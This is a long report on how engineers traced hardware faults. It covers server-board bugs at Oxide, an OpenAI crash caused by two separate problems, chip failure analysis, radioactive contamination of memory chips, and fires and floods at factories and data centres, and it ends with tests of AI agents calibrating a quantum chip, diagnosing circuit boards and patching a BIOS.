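Oxide had two problems with its network card. At first the card would not start, though every signal the engineers measured was within specification. They took a working card of the same type and changed its parts until it failed too, which showed that a resistor on Oxide's board had the wrong value. The resistor pulls a pin towards ground to select the card's clock, but another resistor inside the chip pulls the pin the other way. Oxide's 1,000-ohm resistor was too weak to overcome the internal one, and a 499-ohm resistor worked.

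After that the card started, but on some machines a few of the parallel lanes that carry data between it and the processor occasionally failed to train. Training happens at each start, when the two chips send test patterns over every lane and adjust their circuits until the bits arrive reliably. Restarting the machine often fixed the problem, which made it hard to study.

Oxide's engineers decoded the processor's record of the training steps and found the step at which training failed, but not the cause. After a long series of experiments with changes to the start-up software, they found that the lanes always trained if the card received a second reset signal. They then learned that the start-up firmware in ordinary servers already sends two reset signals.

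In *Andreessen's Folly*, Cantrill says that Chelsio, the card's maker, confirmed the flaw had been in its products for 19 years. Other computers had hidden it by sending a second reset, probably to suit some older device that nobody has identified, so no test in an ordinary server could have exposed it. Oxide had written its own start-up software, which sent only one reset because one should be enough. The details of this case come only from Cantrill's talks, in which he says the debugging took weeks.

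### Drives that all reset at once

A later fault appeared in only some units of the server. At the trading firm Jane Street, one machine lost all ten of its drives every day or two, and the operating system then restarted. Oxide's engineers suspected the drives or their own start-up software. Small power controllers beside the drives could record the highest and lowest voltages they received, so the engineers changed the server's firmware to read those values.

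The supply had dropped from 12 volts to just under 8 for a few thousandths of a second. The other components could tolerate that, but the drives could not. Cantrill traces the drop to the converter that turns the rack's 54 volts into 12, and says that 3 percent of Oxide's servers had the problem. The converter's supplier could not reproduce the problem at first, but later found that a circuit for sensing the input voltage had too little margin. Resistors and capacitors always vary slightly, and in some converters the variations added up, so those converters reacted to a drop in input voltage that had not happened.

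### Data that changed between readings

In mid-2023 Oxide was installing new software on about a dozen servers in its office. The installer reported success, but two servers would not start because the stored operating system was corrupt. When the engineers ran the installation again, both worked.

Oxide and Friends' *Adventures in Data Corruption* describes the search for the source of corrupted data. John Gallagher, who had worked on the installer, suspected that the data had gone wrong on the way to the disk. He did not yet know enough to fix the problem, so he added two checks. The first computed a hash of the data as it arrived from the network, and the second read the data back from the disk and computed the hash again. He expected the second check to fail, but the first failed instead, on two or three servers each time the team updated a whole rack.

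The engineers compared the bad files with the originals and found long runs of zeros where data should have been. Rain Paharia then changed the networking library to stop whenever a block of incoming data was all zeros, and print the block. The library stopped, but the block it printed contained the correct data. In other tests, the same block alternated between right and wrong. This continued even after the engineers moved the program to processor cores it had never used, so a fault in a single core could not explain it. They considered bad memory chips, the networking code and their own tracing tool, but none of these explained all the symptoms. The same program ran without errors on Linux and macOS.

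Adam Leventhal, another engineer, listed the memory addresses of the corrupted blocks. The program was using almost 2 gigabytes of memory, but all the bad blocks were within about 600 kilobytes of each other, or 0.03 percent of the total. Leventhal had no idea what this meant and almost didn't mention it. A colleague recognized one of the addresses as one that Oxide's start-up software used for a temporary copy of the operating system's files. The software should have removed the entry afterwards but hadn't. Once the engineers removed it, the corruption stopped.

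That still didn't explain how a leftover entry in the operating system could affect an ordinary program. Programs use virtual addresses, and the processor translates each one into a physical location using tables that the operating system maintains. To save time, the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache. Processors also speculate, starting on likely next steps before they know whether the program needs them.

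For brief moments, the operating system used a table that still held the leftover entry. The processor sometimes looked up that entry speculatively and cached the translation, although no instruction had called for it. If the operating system then copied network data to a program's buffer at the same virtual address, it used the cached translation and put the data in the wrong place. The symptoms came and went depending on whether the wrong translation was in the cache.

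Oxide and Friends also describes how Cantrill tested this explanation. Turning off all speculation made the machine extremely slow. Turning off only speculative translations for data made the corruption much rarer, and turning them off for both data and instructions eliminated it. The engineers then reproduced the effect on AMD's own reference system and on a newer generation of processor, so their chips were not defective.

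Oxide and AMD disagreed about whether a processor should behave this way, and Cantrill says AMD does not consider it a bug. The corruption required both the speculation and Oxide's failure to remove the entry. The main search took about a week, because the engineers had found a way to make the failure happen in 10 to 15 percent of attempts. As a stopgap before the full repair, the installer reserved 2 gigabytes of memory that it never used, which kept its data away from the bad addresses.

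### One crash with two causes

Oxide's engineers could assume they were looking for one fault at a time, but a team at OpenAI spent days unable to make sense of a crash because it was really two separate problems. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes how a database service behind ChatGPT kept crashing in a way that ordinary program errors almost never cause. A function would finish and then jump to an address that held no code. In some crashes the return address was zero, and in others the register that tracks the stack, the program's working memory, was off by 8 bytes.

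The team ruled out hardware early, because the crashes had occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. They spent a few days reconstructing a single crash in detail, then read the operating system's source code, looking for a bug that might explain it. Every theory had strong evidence against it.

The team made progress when it studied all the crashes together instead of one at a time. When a program crashes, the service saves a copy of its memory, called a core dump. ChatGPT wrote a script that read the processor's registers from each dump, discarded known false matches and sorted the rest by type. The team ran the script on every dump from the previous year.

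The crashes with a zero return address were spread over many clusters and regions. The others all came from one region, had a clear starting date and never occurred on virtual machines that had been running for a long time. OpenAI rents virtual machines from Microsoft, and one physical computer may host several in turn. The pattern suggested that a single bad computer was damaging whichever virtual machine landed on it. The team traced the second type of crash to one computer and stopped using it, and those crashes ended.

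The remaining crashes came from a flaw, more than 18 years old, in GNU libunwind, a widely used library that helps a program recover after an error. The library uses a temporary area of the stack to hold the address where the program should resume. One instruction releases that area, and the next reads the address from it. If the operating system interrupts the program between the two, it can overwrite the address with zero.

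The gap between the two instructions lasts only about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, so the team at first thought the bug was too rare to matter. But their service interrupted itself about every 10⁻² seconds, so each recovery had about a 1 in 100 million chance of going wrong. An overloaded machine could go through 10,000 recoveries a second, so it would crash about every 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. The service's machines together had more than a dozen of these crashes a day. A change earlier in the year had made each interruption use more of the stack, which exposed the old flaw.

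Each bug had hidden the other. The team had ruled out error recovery because some crashes occurred in code that never used it, but the bad host had caused all of those. They had also ruled out hardware because crashes were widespread, but the library had caused the widespread ones.

The evidence for the library bug is very strong, since the team found the faulty instructions and wrote a small program that triggers the crash. The evidence that the host was faulty is more circumstantial. Several weeks of stress tests never reproduced the error, and Bronson gives no physical cause. But the crashes followed one machine and stopped when it left service, which is hard to explain unless the machine was faulty. It is also unsurprising that the stress tests didn't reproduce the error, given how rarely some of ByteDance's defective GPUs made mistakes.

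### Finding the flaw inside a chip

To learn why a particular chip miscalculates, engineers have to find a flaw that may be a few nanometres across. This work, called failure analysis, begins with tests that leave the chip intact, because each later step destroys some of the evidence.

Engineers start with electrical tests. An unusual current at one pin can reveal a short circuit or a damaged input. For a fault deep in the logic, they rerun the factory's scan tests and note which storage cells record a wrong bit. Software then works backwards through the circuit to list the gates that could have caused that pattern. If X-rays of the package show a cracked solder joint, there is no need to open the chip.

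If the fault is in the silicon, engineers next open the package. Strong acid dissolves the plastic around an ordinary chip without attacking the silicon. Large accelerators usually sit face down under a metal lid, so engineers remove the lid and grind the back of the chip thinner. They then power the chip to locate the fault. A leaking transistor gives off heat and a faint infrared glow, which a sensitive camera can photograph through the back of the chip because silicon is transparent to much of the infrared. Engineers can also scan a laser across the chip, warming one point at a time, and monitor the current, which changes differently when the laser warms a damaged wire than when it warms a sound one.

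Engineers must locate the fault precisely because the next tool, a focused ion beam, can expose only a tiny area. It cuts a trench, often about ten micrometres wide, that reveals the chip's layers from the side. An accelerator of 8 cm² has room for 8 million squares of that width, so a random cut would almost certainly miss the fault.

Engineers then photograph the cut face with a scanning electron microscope, which shows details down to about a nanometre, enough to see a void in a wire. To examine a transistor's insulator, they may cut a slice less than 100 nanometres thick and pass the electron beam through it, which can show individual rows of atoms.

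The same beam can identify a foreign material. When it knocks an inner electron out of an atom, an outer electron drops into the gap and the atom emits an X-ray whose energy depends on the element. Iron produces a peak at 6.4 thousand electronvolts and copper at 8.0 thousand, so engineers can tell a speck of steel from stray copper wiring material. They still have to work out how the material got there, which may mean testing the factory's chemicals and machines.

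The whole process can take days or weeks, and it works best on permanent faults. A slow gate that fails once in a million operations may give off no unusual light and look normal under a microscope.

### Radioactive packages and contaminated acid

Some contamination leaves no trace visible under a microscope. In the 1970s, memory chip makers noticed single bits changing at random. The errors appeared in different places each time and left the cells undamaged. Engineers tended to suspect electrical noise or weak cells, but neither explained the errors in healthy chips.

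Timothy May and Murray Woods of Intel found the cause of random bit errors in memory chips and published it in 1978. The ceramic and glass in chip packages contained a few parts per million of uranium and thorium, which emit alpha particles as they decay. An alpha particle with an energy of 5 million electronvolts frees about 1.4 million electrons in silicon, comparable to the charge that stored one bit in the chips of the time. May and Woods measured how many alpha particles the packaging materials gave off. When they exposed working chips to stronger sources, the same kind of error appeared.

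Later histories of the episode trace some of the worst packages to a ceramics factory that drew its water from a river downstream of an old uranium mine. Chip makers responded with purer materials, protective coatings over the memory cells, and error-correcting codes.

IBM had a similar problem in 1987, when some of its memory chips began to make far more errors than before. James Ziegler and colleagues at IBM described the case in 1996. This time the radioactivity came from the chips themselves, which contained traces of polonium-210. IBM traced the polonium to nitric acid used in its factory, and then to the acid's supplier. The supplier cleaned its bottles with jets of air that passed over polonium, whose radiation removes static so that dust won't cling. Some of the polonium had escaped into the bottles.

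The X-ray method used in failure analysis could not have detected the trace of polonium-210 here, which only a detector that counts the emitted particles could find. Half of any sample of polonium-210 decays in 138 days, so fewer than 5,000 atoms on a square centimetre are enough to produce one decay an hour. The surface of a silicon crystal has several hundred trillion atoms in the same area, and the X-ray method typically detects an element only if it makes up at least about one in a thousand of them.

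A detector that also measures energy can identify the source, because polonium-210 emits alpha particles at 5.3 million electronvolts, while uranium and its decay products emit them at a range of energies. Polonium-210 also has a short half-life, so contamination becomes harder to detect over time. A chip returned after a year of use would have only about a sixth of its original radioactivity, whereas the radioactivity of uranium in a package would hardly change.

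### Common patterns and untold cases

In almost all these searches, the turning point was a new measurement. Until then, AMD's tester did not check for the regulator's message, the installer did not check data on arrival, and OpenAI had no reliable list of its own crashes. More reasoning about the old evidence would probably not have helped much, because in several cases it was misleading. Cantrill goes further, concluding that intelligence alone cannot solve such problems.

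Documentation was often wrong or incomplete. Oxide and Friends gives another example from the first server board, where a chip seemed to disrupt a set of wires it was not connected to. The chip controlled the power to a small part that passed signals between circuits at two different voltages, and that part behaved unpredictably when one side had no power. One manufacturer's data sheet did not explain how the part worked, and the other's referred readers to online videos for an explanation. Two boards in the same state behaved differently, so the engineers thought for a while that only one was faulty.

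Many of the failures also had more than one cause, or occurred alongside other faults that made the cause harder to find. The weak 0.9-volt supply, for example, needed fixing but was unrelated to the resets. An engineer who finds a plausible fault therefore has to check that removing it stops the original symptom, as Oxide did with the copper tape.

These cases overrepresent dramatic problems that were eventually solved, because those are the ones people tell stories about. Oxide also had easier problems. When a new batch of its drive cards failed completely, the engineers looked at the parts and saw that the factory had loaded the wrong reel, so each card had an inverter where it needed an AND gate. By Cantrill's account, they found the cause in under two hours, though repairing about 1,200 cards took four days.

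Oxide and Friends calls the bring-up of Oxide's next server "amazingly smooth". Contractors had drawn much of the first board while Oxide was still hiring electrical engineers, and the same part sometimes had different layouts on different boards. For the new server, a team of six was responsible for the design from the start and built a single library of parts. They also moved more functions into programmable chips, which engineers can change without soldering, and tested their software beforehand on AMD's reference system.

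Unsolved cases are even less likely to become public. Chip makers could not reproduce many of the faults in the processors Google returned, and a fault that nobody can reproduce rarely gets a published explanation.

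## Disaster reports: floods, fires and power loss at factories and data centres

A fire, flood or power failure can stop thousands of working machines at once. At a factory, this reduces the supply of new hardware. At a data centre, it interrupts services and may destroy data with no copy elsewhere.

### Factories and mines

The table lists four disasters that interrupted the supply of computer hardware or the materials used to make it. The loss figures come from the companies.

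| Event | What stopped | For how long | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thai floods, October 2011 | Western Digital's hard-disk factories | About two months until partial production | Shipments fell from 57.8 million drives a quarter to 28.5 million |
| Texas freeze, February 2021 | Samsung's chip factory in Austin | About six weeks until nearly normal production | About 71,000 wafers affected, worth US$270–360 million |
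| Hurricane Helene, September 2024 | Quartz mines at Spruce Pine, North Carolina | About two weeks at Sibelco, the larger producer | Minor damage to Sibelco's plants |
| Earthquake in southern Taiwan, January 2025 | Several TSMC factories | Days | About US$160 million after insurance |

The Texas shutdown did serious harm to a factory without damaging the building. The local utility ordered large customers to shut down because the grid was short of power. Samsung had enough warning to prepare its machines and wafers, but it still needed weeks to recover after the power returned.

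A power loss can ruin wafers in process because many steps depend on exact timing. A wafer left in an etching bath keeps dissolving, and one in a furnace that loses power cools at the wrong rate. Bare silicon slowly oxidizes in air, so some wafers have to reach the next machine within hours. The clean room's air also goes unfiltered when the fans stop, and particles settle on exposed surfaces. Engineers then have to clean and recalibrate hundreds of machines and run test wafers before resuming production. An earthquake can also break wafers and crack furnace tubes.

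The Thai floods did more lasting harm because water stood inside the factories for weeks and also flooded many of their suppliers. Western Digital made about 60 percent of its drives in Thailand, and its factory in Malaysia could not make up for the lost production.

The storm at Spruce Pine did more damage to roads and power lines than to the quartz plants, and stocks further along the supply chain made up for the lost supply. Spruce Pine had looked like a worse bottleneck because its mines supply most of the very pure quartz used to make crucibles for melting silicon.

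### Water, soot and heat

Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2023) gives an unusually full account of a leak and fire in a Paris building where Google rents space. A cooling pipe leaked on the night of April 25–26, 2023. Water ran into a room of backup batteries, which caught fire, and into a hall that held one of Google's server clusters. Google's engineers shut down that cluster about three hours after the leak began. Later that night the building's fire-suppression system ran out of water, and the fire department ordered a complete power shutdown. Firefighters had the fire under control nine hours after the first smoke, but the risk of reignition lasted almost seven more hours.

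Switching off wet equipment early can save it. Water from a pipe contains dissolved salts, so it conducts electricity and can short-circuit a live board. While the power is on, the voltage also drives metal from one contact towards another, where it can build up into a conducting thread. A board that was off when it got wet may work again after cleaning and drying, although any salt left on it can still corrode the metal.

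Smoke does similar damage and spreads further. Soot is mostly carbon, which conducts electricity, and it holds moisture against the metal. Burning cable insulation often gives off hydrogen chloride, which forms hydrochloric acid in damp air. Google found greasy soot throughout the wet cluster. Cleaners had to take the racks apart, clean them and reassemble them before anyone could turn them on. Google recovered all its customers' data this way, then scrapped the cluster because of the smoke damage.

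Heat can shut down a data centre even without a fire. Without cooling, a hall that uses a megawatt of power and holds 5,000 cubic metres of air would warm by one degree every six seconds if the air absorbed all the heat. In practice the walls and equipment absorb most of it, so operators have longer to react.

Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) describes a power failure at a Dutch data centre on the night of July 15–16, 2026. The voltage from the grid dropped for 3 milliseconds, and breakers disconnected both of the building's power feeds. Backup power took over on one feed but failed on the other. Two of the three affected rows of servers moved to the working feed, but the third overloaded a breaker and lost power completely.

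The chillers still had power, but the cooling failed because their controller had gone offline and did not restart the pumps that circulate the water. Construction work had put the spare cooling system out of use. The hall reached 44°C. Some machines shut themselves down, and engineers could still reach the others to turn them off. Technicians restored the cooling after four and a half hours by switching the pumps to manual control, but customers had nearly 15 hours of disruption in all.

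### When the copies share a building

Google's Paris region has three buildings with separate power, cooling and networks, so the loss of one should not have stopped the other two. But when one building lost power, the others stopped too, because Google had mistakenly kept two of the three copies of an internal database called Spanner in that building, instead of one in each. The database accepts a change only if at least two copies agree.

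The arithmetic is the same as for von Neumann's majority vote. Suppose each building is down 0.1 percent of the time, independently of the others. With one copy in each building, the database stops only when at least two buildings are down, or about 0.0003 percent of the time. With two copies in one building, it stops whenever that building is down, or 0.1 percent of the time. The misplaced copy therefore made the database about 330 times as likely to be unavailable, which is no better than running it in a single building.

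The failure then spread to customers' replicated disks, even though Google had correctly arranged them so that none had both copies in the closed building. The disks relied on Spanner to determine which copy was primary, and without it 79 percent of them became read-only. Spanner was down for nearly 14 hours, and most of the region recovered about 26 hours after the leak began. Google's list of affected services includes Vertex AI Batch Prediction, which runs trained AI models on large sets of data. Some functions that customers use to manage their machines also failed worldwide for more than four hours because they were waiting for a response from Paris.

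A fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon on September 26, 2025 did far more damage because many of the systems there had no standby elsewhere. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) summarizes the state auditors' findings. After an earlier data centre fire, the service had recognized the danger of keeping lithium batteries near servers and hired contractors to move the batteries to the basement. The work passed through illegal subcontracts to unregistered companies, which took the battery racks apart without fully cutting the power or properly insulating the cables. The auditors think sparks between two racks started the fire.

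An overheated lithium battery can undergo thermal runaway, in which the heat sets off reactions that release more heat. The reactions also produce oxygen, so a gas that smothers ordinary flames has little effect. Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Restored* reports that the gas system in Daejeon went off but did not put out the fire, and that firefighters limited their use of water out of concern for the computers. According to the auditors, staff had asked them to hold back on water but had not cut the power to the computer room or covered the equipment with waterproof sheets. The Korea Times (2025) reports that the fire burned for nearly 22 hours, destroyed 384 batteries and took 647 government systems offline.

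Officials later raised that number to 709. They restored the last one 95 days after the fire, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*.

A service needs working machines as well as backed-up data. The fire destroyed the equipment of 96 systems. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 95 of them had backups. The exception was G-Drive, which held civil servants' work documents and lost 858 terabytes of data. None of the 96 had standby servers at another site, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*.

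Poor planning made the delay worse. The auditors found that the service had set no target times for recovery and began with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 highest-priority systems, 12 took more than three weeks to restore. A study for the auditors put the total damage at about 351 billion won (roughly US$250 million), more than three times the service's own estimate, which was based on replacement cost.

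Building standby systems after a disaster is slow too. Edaily's *‘행정망 마비’ 되풀이 막을까…윤호중, 화재 1년 국정자원 점검* (2026) reports that 97 major systems at Daejeon will get disaster recovery in stages until 2028. *공공정보시스템 1시간내 복구...국정자원 대전센터 폐쇄* (최, 2026) reports that the government wants its most important systems to be able to recover within an hour and plans to close the Daejeon centre.

### When several buildings fail together

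Keeping copies in several buildings protects against a fire in one of them, but a larger disaster can reach them all. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres meant to fail independently. Fortune (2026) reports that the zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometres of each other.

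On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike close to a facility in Bahrain damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, so recovery plans that relied on moving work between zones failed (TeleGeography, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). In April Bahrain lost a second zone, and the whole region went offline.

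AWS announced on September 15 that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain exceeded what the company's redundancy could withstand. Most customers had already resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who relied on the zones to back each other up and kept no copy outside the region lost their data permanently.

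DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* describes a recent attack outside the Gulf, a drone strike on a data centre in Vladimir that belongs to the Russian technology company Yandex.

### Copying a model and replacing a factory

A trained AI model is easy to protect from the loss of a building, because it can be copied to another city quickly. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 11 minutes. A checkpoint for resuming training is larger because it also includes the optimizer's running averages and usually a more precise copy of the parameters. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, the Llama checkpoint is about 5.7 terabytes and takes an hour and a quarter to transfer. A checkpoint for a model with 2 trillion parameters would take about six hours. The data lost from G-Drive was about 150 times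 the size of the Llama checkpoint, and the same connection could have copied it in eight days.

A company that loses a data centre can therefore keep its model, but it still needs accelerators to run it. It could restart within hours if it had spare capacity at another site. Otherwise, it would have to rent capacity or wait. Justin Copie, who runs a company that resells AWS services, told Haranas that people don't realize how scarce computing capacity for AI is.

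Replacing the building takes much longer. Six months after the strikes, AWS was still working on replacements in the Emirates, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Accidents can also delay a site's opening. The AI cloud company Nscale is probably about six months late with a data centre it is building in Norway, according to ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026). A transformer fire, cooling system leaks, construction delays and restrictions from local authorities all contributed.

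Chip factories take even longer to replace. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. A company can send a chip's designs abroad as easily as a model's parameters, but another factory can't use them without suitable machines, free capacity and usually months of work to adapt the design. If a disaster destroyed a leading factory, models already trained would keep running on existing chips, but the supply of new chips would fall for years. The four disasters in the table were much less severe, since every factory resumed production within months.

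### What incident reports leave out

Operators can't work out how likely the next disaster is from detailed accounts of individual ones. The Energy Incident Register, a public database, lists 8 fires and power failures at data centres worldwide in 2024, 20 in 2025 and 19 in 2026 by mid-October, according to ServerNews' *С 2024 года количество пожаров и отключений электропитания ЦОД выросло* (2026). The increase is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that data centres have become more dangerous, because there are more of them each year and journalists pay them more attention.

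The register also depends on press coverage. Its entry *Car crashes into transformer in Khairthal, Rajasthan, causing fire and power cut* (Energy Incident Register, 2026) relies on an Indian news report and is labelled "provisional". Eight incidents in a year is implausibly low for the whole world, so the register must miss many. Calculating a true rate would require a complete count of incidents and of the data centres at risk.

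Effects on AI are especially hard to trace. The operators' accounts of these disasters mention no interrupted training runs, but companies might not disclose where they train their models, and cloud providers' reports rarely identify their customers' work. ServerNews' *Пожар из-за литиевых АКБ в индийском ЦОД STT GDC нанёс масштабный ущерб* (2026), for example, describes a battery fire in New Delhi that affected Google and several other customers.

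On average, AI developers may lose less time to disasters than to everyday failures. If a disaster closed a site for two weeks every ten years, the site would lose about 0.4 percent of its running time. Salpekar and colleagues report that Meta loses 3 to 5 percent of the time to ordinary interruptions in a job on about 32,000 GPUs, roughly twice as many as Llama 3 405B used. But the disaster frequency here is only an assumption, and the average doesn't show how much a fire would harm a company that lost its only large cluster.

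Near misses are more common than disasters and reveal the same weaknesses, so records of them would help engineers estimate the risk, but operators rarely publish any. In the Dutch data centre, a brief dip in voltage exposed two hidden flaws, the overloaded breaker and the controller that went offline. If the backup power had started and the pumps had kept running, Google would have had no outage to report.

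## Tests of AI systems on physical hardware

Repairing a faulty device requires measuring it, interpreting the results and then changing something. Researchers have tested software on each of these tasks, but seldom on all three together, and a few engineers have written about using AI to fix their own machines. People did the physical work in nearly every case.

### A circuit evolved on a real chip

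Adrian Thompson, in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a 1996 experiment in which a computer designed a circuit by trial and error on a real chip instead of in a simulation. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose logic cells a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits. The circuit had to output one steady voltage for a 1-kilohertz tone and another for a 10-kilohertz tone. This would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson allowed only 100 cells and no clock, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds.

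The computer started with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each one into the chip, played ten half-second tones, and scored the circuit by how much its average output voltage differed between the two frequencies. It then kept the best string, made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering strings that had scored well, and tested again. Running 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit made no visible errors.

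To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at 0 or 1 and checked whether the circuit still worked. Some cells had no path of wires to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse. This could not happen if cells affected each other only through their wires, as they do in the digital model of the chip, so these cells must have influenced their neighbours by some other physical route.

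Thompson's circuits did not transfer reliably. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) reports that the circuits performed worse in a different part of the same chip and came to depend on conditions during the search, such as temperature. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) makes the stronger claim that the tone circuit worked only at the laboratory's temperature.

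Chips of the same model also differ. When Whitley and colleagues loaded one simple oscillator into four modern FPGAs, its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz. An ordinary digital design has a timing margin that absorbs such differences, but a circuit that relies on exact delays may not work on another chip. Thompson's search did not select against such circuits, because it tested every candidate in the same place. He later built equipment that tested circuits under a range of conditions during the search.

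### An AI agent calibrates a quantum chip

Thompson's program controlled a real device but had no knowledge of electronics. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of an AI agent that had both control of a device and knowledge of electronics. The agent was built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, and could run software tools over many steps. Researchers at MIT, with advice from OpenAI, used it to calibrate a quantum chip that nobody had measured before.

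The chip had six superconducting qubits, small circuits whose two lowest energy levels serve as 0 and 1. The designers meant them to be nearly identical, but small manufacturing differences give each qubit its own frequencies, which researchers must find before they can use the qubit. Each qubit sits beside a resonator, a circuit whose response to a microwave pulse depends on the qubit's state. To calibrate the chip, researchers send pulses, measure what comes back, and use each result to choose the settings for the next measurement.

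People had already designed and made the chip, mounted it, connected its cables and cooled it to within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero. After this setup, software controls almost everything in such an experiment, so it is unusually well suited to an AI agent. The researchers also spent several months working out what instructions the agent needed. For each type of measurement, they gave it template code, a list of steps to complete first, tips on choosing settings, common physical causes of failure, and example plots of good and bad results.

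The agent first had to find the six resonators. It scanned a range of frequencies and picked out six small, roughly evenly spaced dips among much larger fluctuations. A resonator connected to a qubit shifts its frequency when the pulse is strong enough to excite the qubit, so the agent checked the dips by raising the power of the pulses, and all six shifted.

The researchers set 40 target measurements for the four fixed-frequency qubits and intervened to improve four of the measurements, so the agent completed 90 percent without such help. That figure comes from one simple chip and depends on the researchers' judgement of which results were good enough.

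The agent had more trouble with a tunable qubit, whose frequency changes with a magnetic field. It had to trace the curve of this change, but the signal was faint over much of the range. After several scans that showed only noise, it found the top of the curve. It took more scans, decided the signal was too weak for a good fit, and stopped. A researcher told it to scan a wider range of fields and suggested better settings, which produced a clearer curve.

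The agent then took a finer scan and, without being asked, checked each slice of the data for a real peak, but it wrongly concluded that the result was acceptable. The researcher pointed out that the curve had probably left the scanned frequency range at the stronger fields. The agent searched there, found clear signals, corrected its prediction and traced the curve properly. The finished plot still contained an unknown line crossing the curve and an unexplained asymmetry, and judging whether such features matter takes experience.

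Once it had the curve, the agent completed the remaining calibrations at one field setting. It then monitored an automated program that took 200 measurements over 12 hours overnight, and later investigated some of the points where measurements had failed.

An experienced researcher needs about a day to characterize a set of fixed-frequency qubits and about a week for tunable ones. Yankelevich and colleagues say that agents generally take longer, though they give no timings. They also note that agents may follow a wrong line of investigation or miss an obvious physical reason for a failure. One possible cause is that models learn much of their physics from published papers, which mostly show final successes and leave out failed measurements.

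More agents would not calibrate one chip faster, because the measurements take up to tens of minutes each and have to run one after another. But an agent can work overnight, and one refrigerator can hold several chips, so the MIT group now uses agents routinely. Chips with connected qubits are much harder to calibrate, but Yankelevich and colleagues cite a June 2026 paper by other researchers on an agent that brought up a 112-qubit processor.

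### Diagnosing faults from test records

A trial at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States used AI to diagnose a circuit board that had failed its tests. *An Agentic Workflow for Quality Control of Front-end Electronics* (Zhang, 2026) describes the boards, which are made for DUNE, a neutrino experiment whose electronics must work at very low temperatures. Each board has 128 channels and goes through 17 tests, both at room temperature and in liquid nitrogen. When a board fails, experts may need a long time to find out why.

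Zhang first built a system around small language models that ran on the laboratory's own computers. On simulated data it could monitor tests, summarize results and answer simple questions, but it could not diagnose a fault as an expert would. Zhang then gave Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from Anthropic, about 100 lines of instructions and access to the test reports, plots and each board's repair history.

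In the one case shown for this model, four tests had failed, all on the same channel. The failure occurred at a resting voltage of 200 millivolts but not at 900, and the digital circuits had passed a test, so the fault was probably in the analogue part. The board had passed at room temperature the same day, so the fault appeared only in the cold. According to the records, similar failures had returned after technicians replaced the chip twice. Claude concluded that the likely cause was a bad solder joint or another assembly flaw, which opened as the board shrank in the liquid nitrogen.

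The diagnosis took about three minutes and cost about $2. Experts on the electronics confirmed it, though Zhang does not describe an inspection of the joint. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also recognized that the fault was real, at half the cost, but its report had weaker evidence.

Claude could make this diagnosis because the test station had already taken the right measurements. It might not have been able to diagnose Oxide's resetting processor, because AMD's power tester never checked for the regulator's missing message. A model given only the tester's results would have found nothing wrong with the power supply.

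AI can also help with failure analysis once engineers have photographed the damage. Kaushik's software, SemiFA, classifies an inspection image, looks up similar past defects and recent data from the factory's machines, and writes a report on the likely cause. This takes 48 seconds, while an expert may need several hours to review the images and write the report. SemiFA doesn't reduce the time needed to open the chip and expose the flaw.

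SemiFA classified 92.1 percent of 140 test images correctly. However, about a third of the 930 images in the collection came from a drawing program, including every example of scratches, particle contamination and cracked edges. SemiFA may have learned to recognize how the program draws these defects, which would not help with a real wafer.

The evidence that SemiFA can find causes is weaker still. A language model wrote the example reports, and another, GPT-4o, graded the system's reasoning. Adding machine data and past cases to the images raised the average grade by 0.86 on a five-point scale, and the machine data helped more than the past cases. The improvement is plausible, since a ring of failures on a wafer has several possible causes and a pressure or temperature record may rule some out. But a good grade from a language model doesn't show that SemiFA named the right cause.

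### Two repairs with a person at the machine

Doug Brown, an electronics hobbyist, had an old computer that worked with 8 gigabytes of memory, twice the official limit, but froze whenever he tried to open its settings menu. That menu is part of the BIOS, the program that starts the computer. In 2026 Brown gave a copy of the BIOS to Claude Opus 5 and asked it to find the problem.

Claude took a little over half an hour to find a mistake in the code that displays the size of each memory module. The code converts the size in megabytes to text by repeatedly dividing by 10, and it stored each result in 8 bits, which can hold values up to 255. A 2-gigabyte module has 2,048 megabytes, which gives 204 when divided by 10 and fits, but a 4-gigabyte module gives 409, so the processor stopped with an error. Claude predicted that the computer would also freeze with a single 4-gigabyte module, even though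 the total would be within the official 4-gigabyte limit, and Brown confirmed this by trying it.

Claude's first repair stopped the computer from starting at all because it moved several other parts of the BIOS that needed to stay at fixed positions. When Brown described the result, Claude found its mistake in six minutes and produced a new version ten minutes later. This time it tested the altered code in a small processor simulator it wrote for the purpose.

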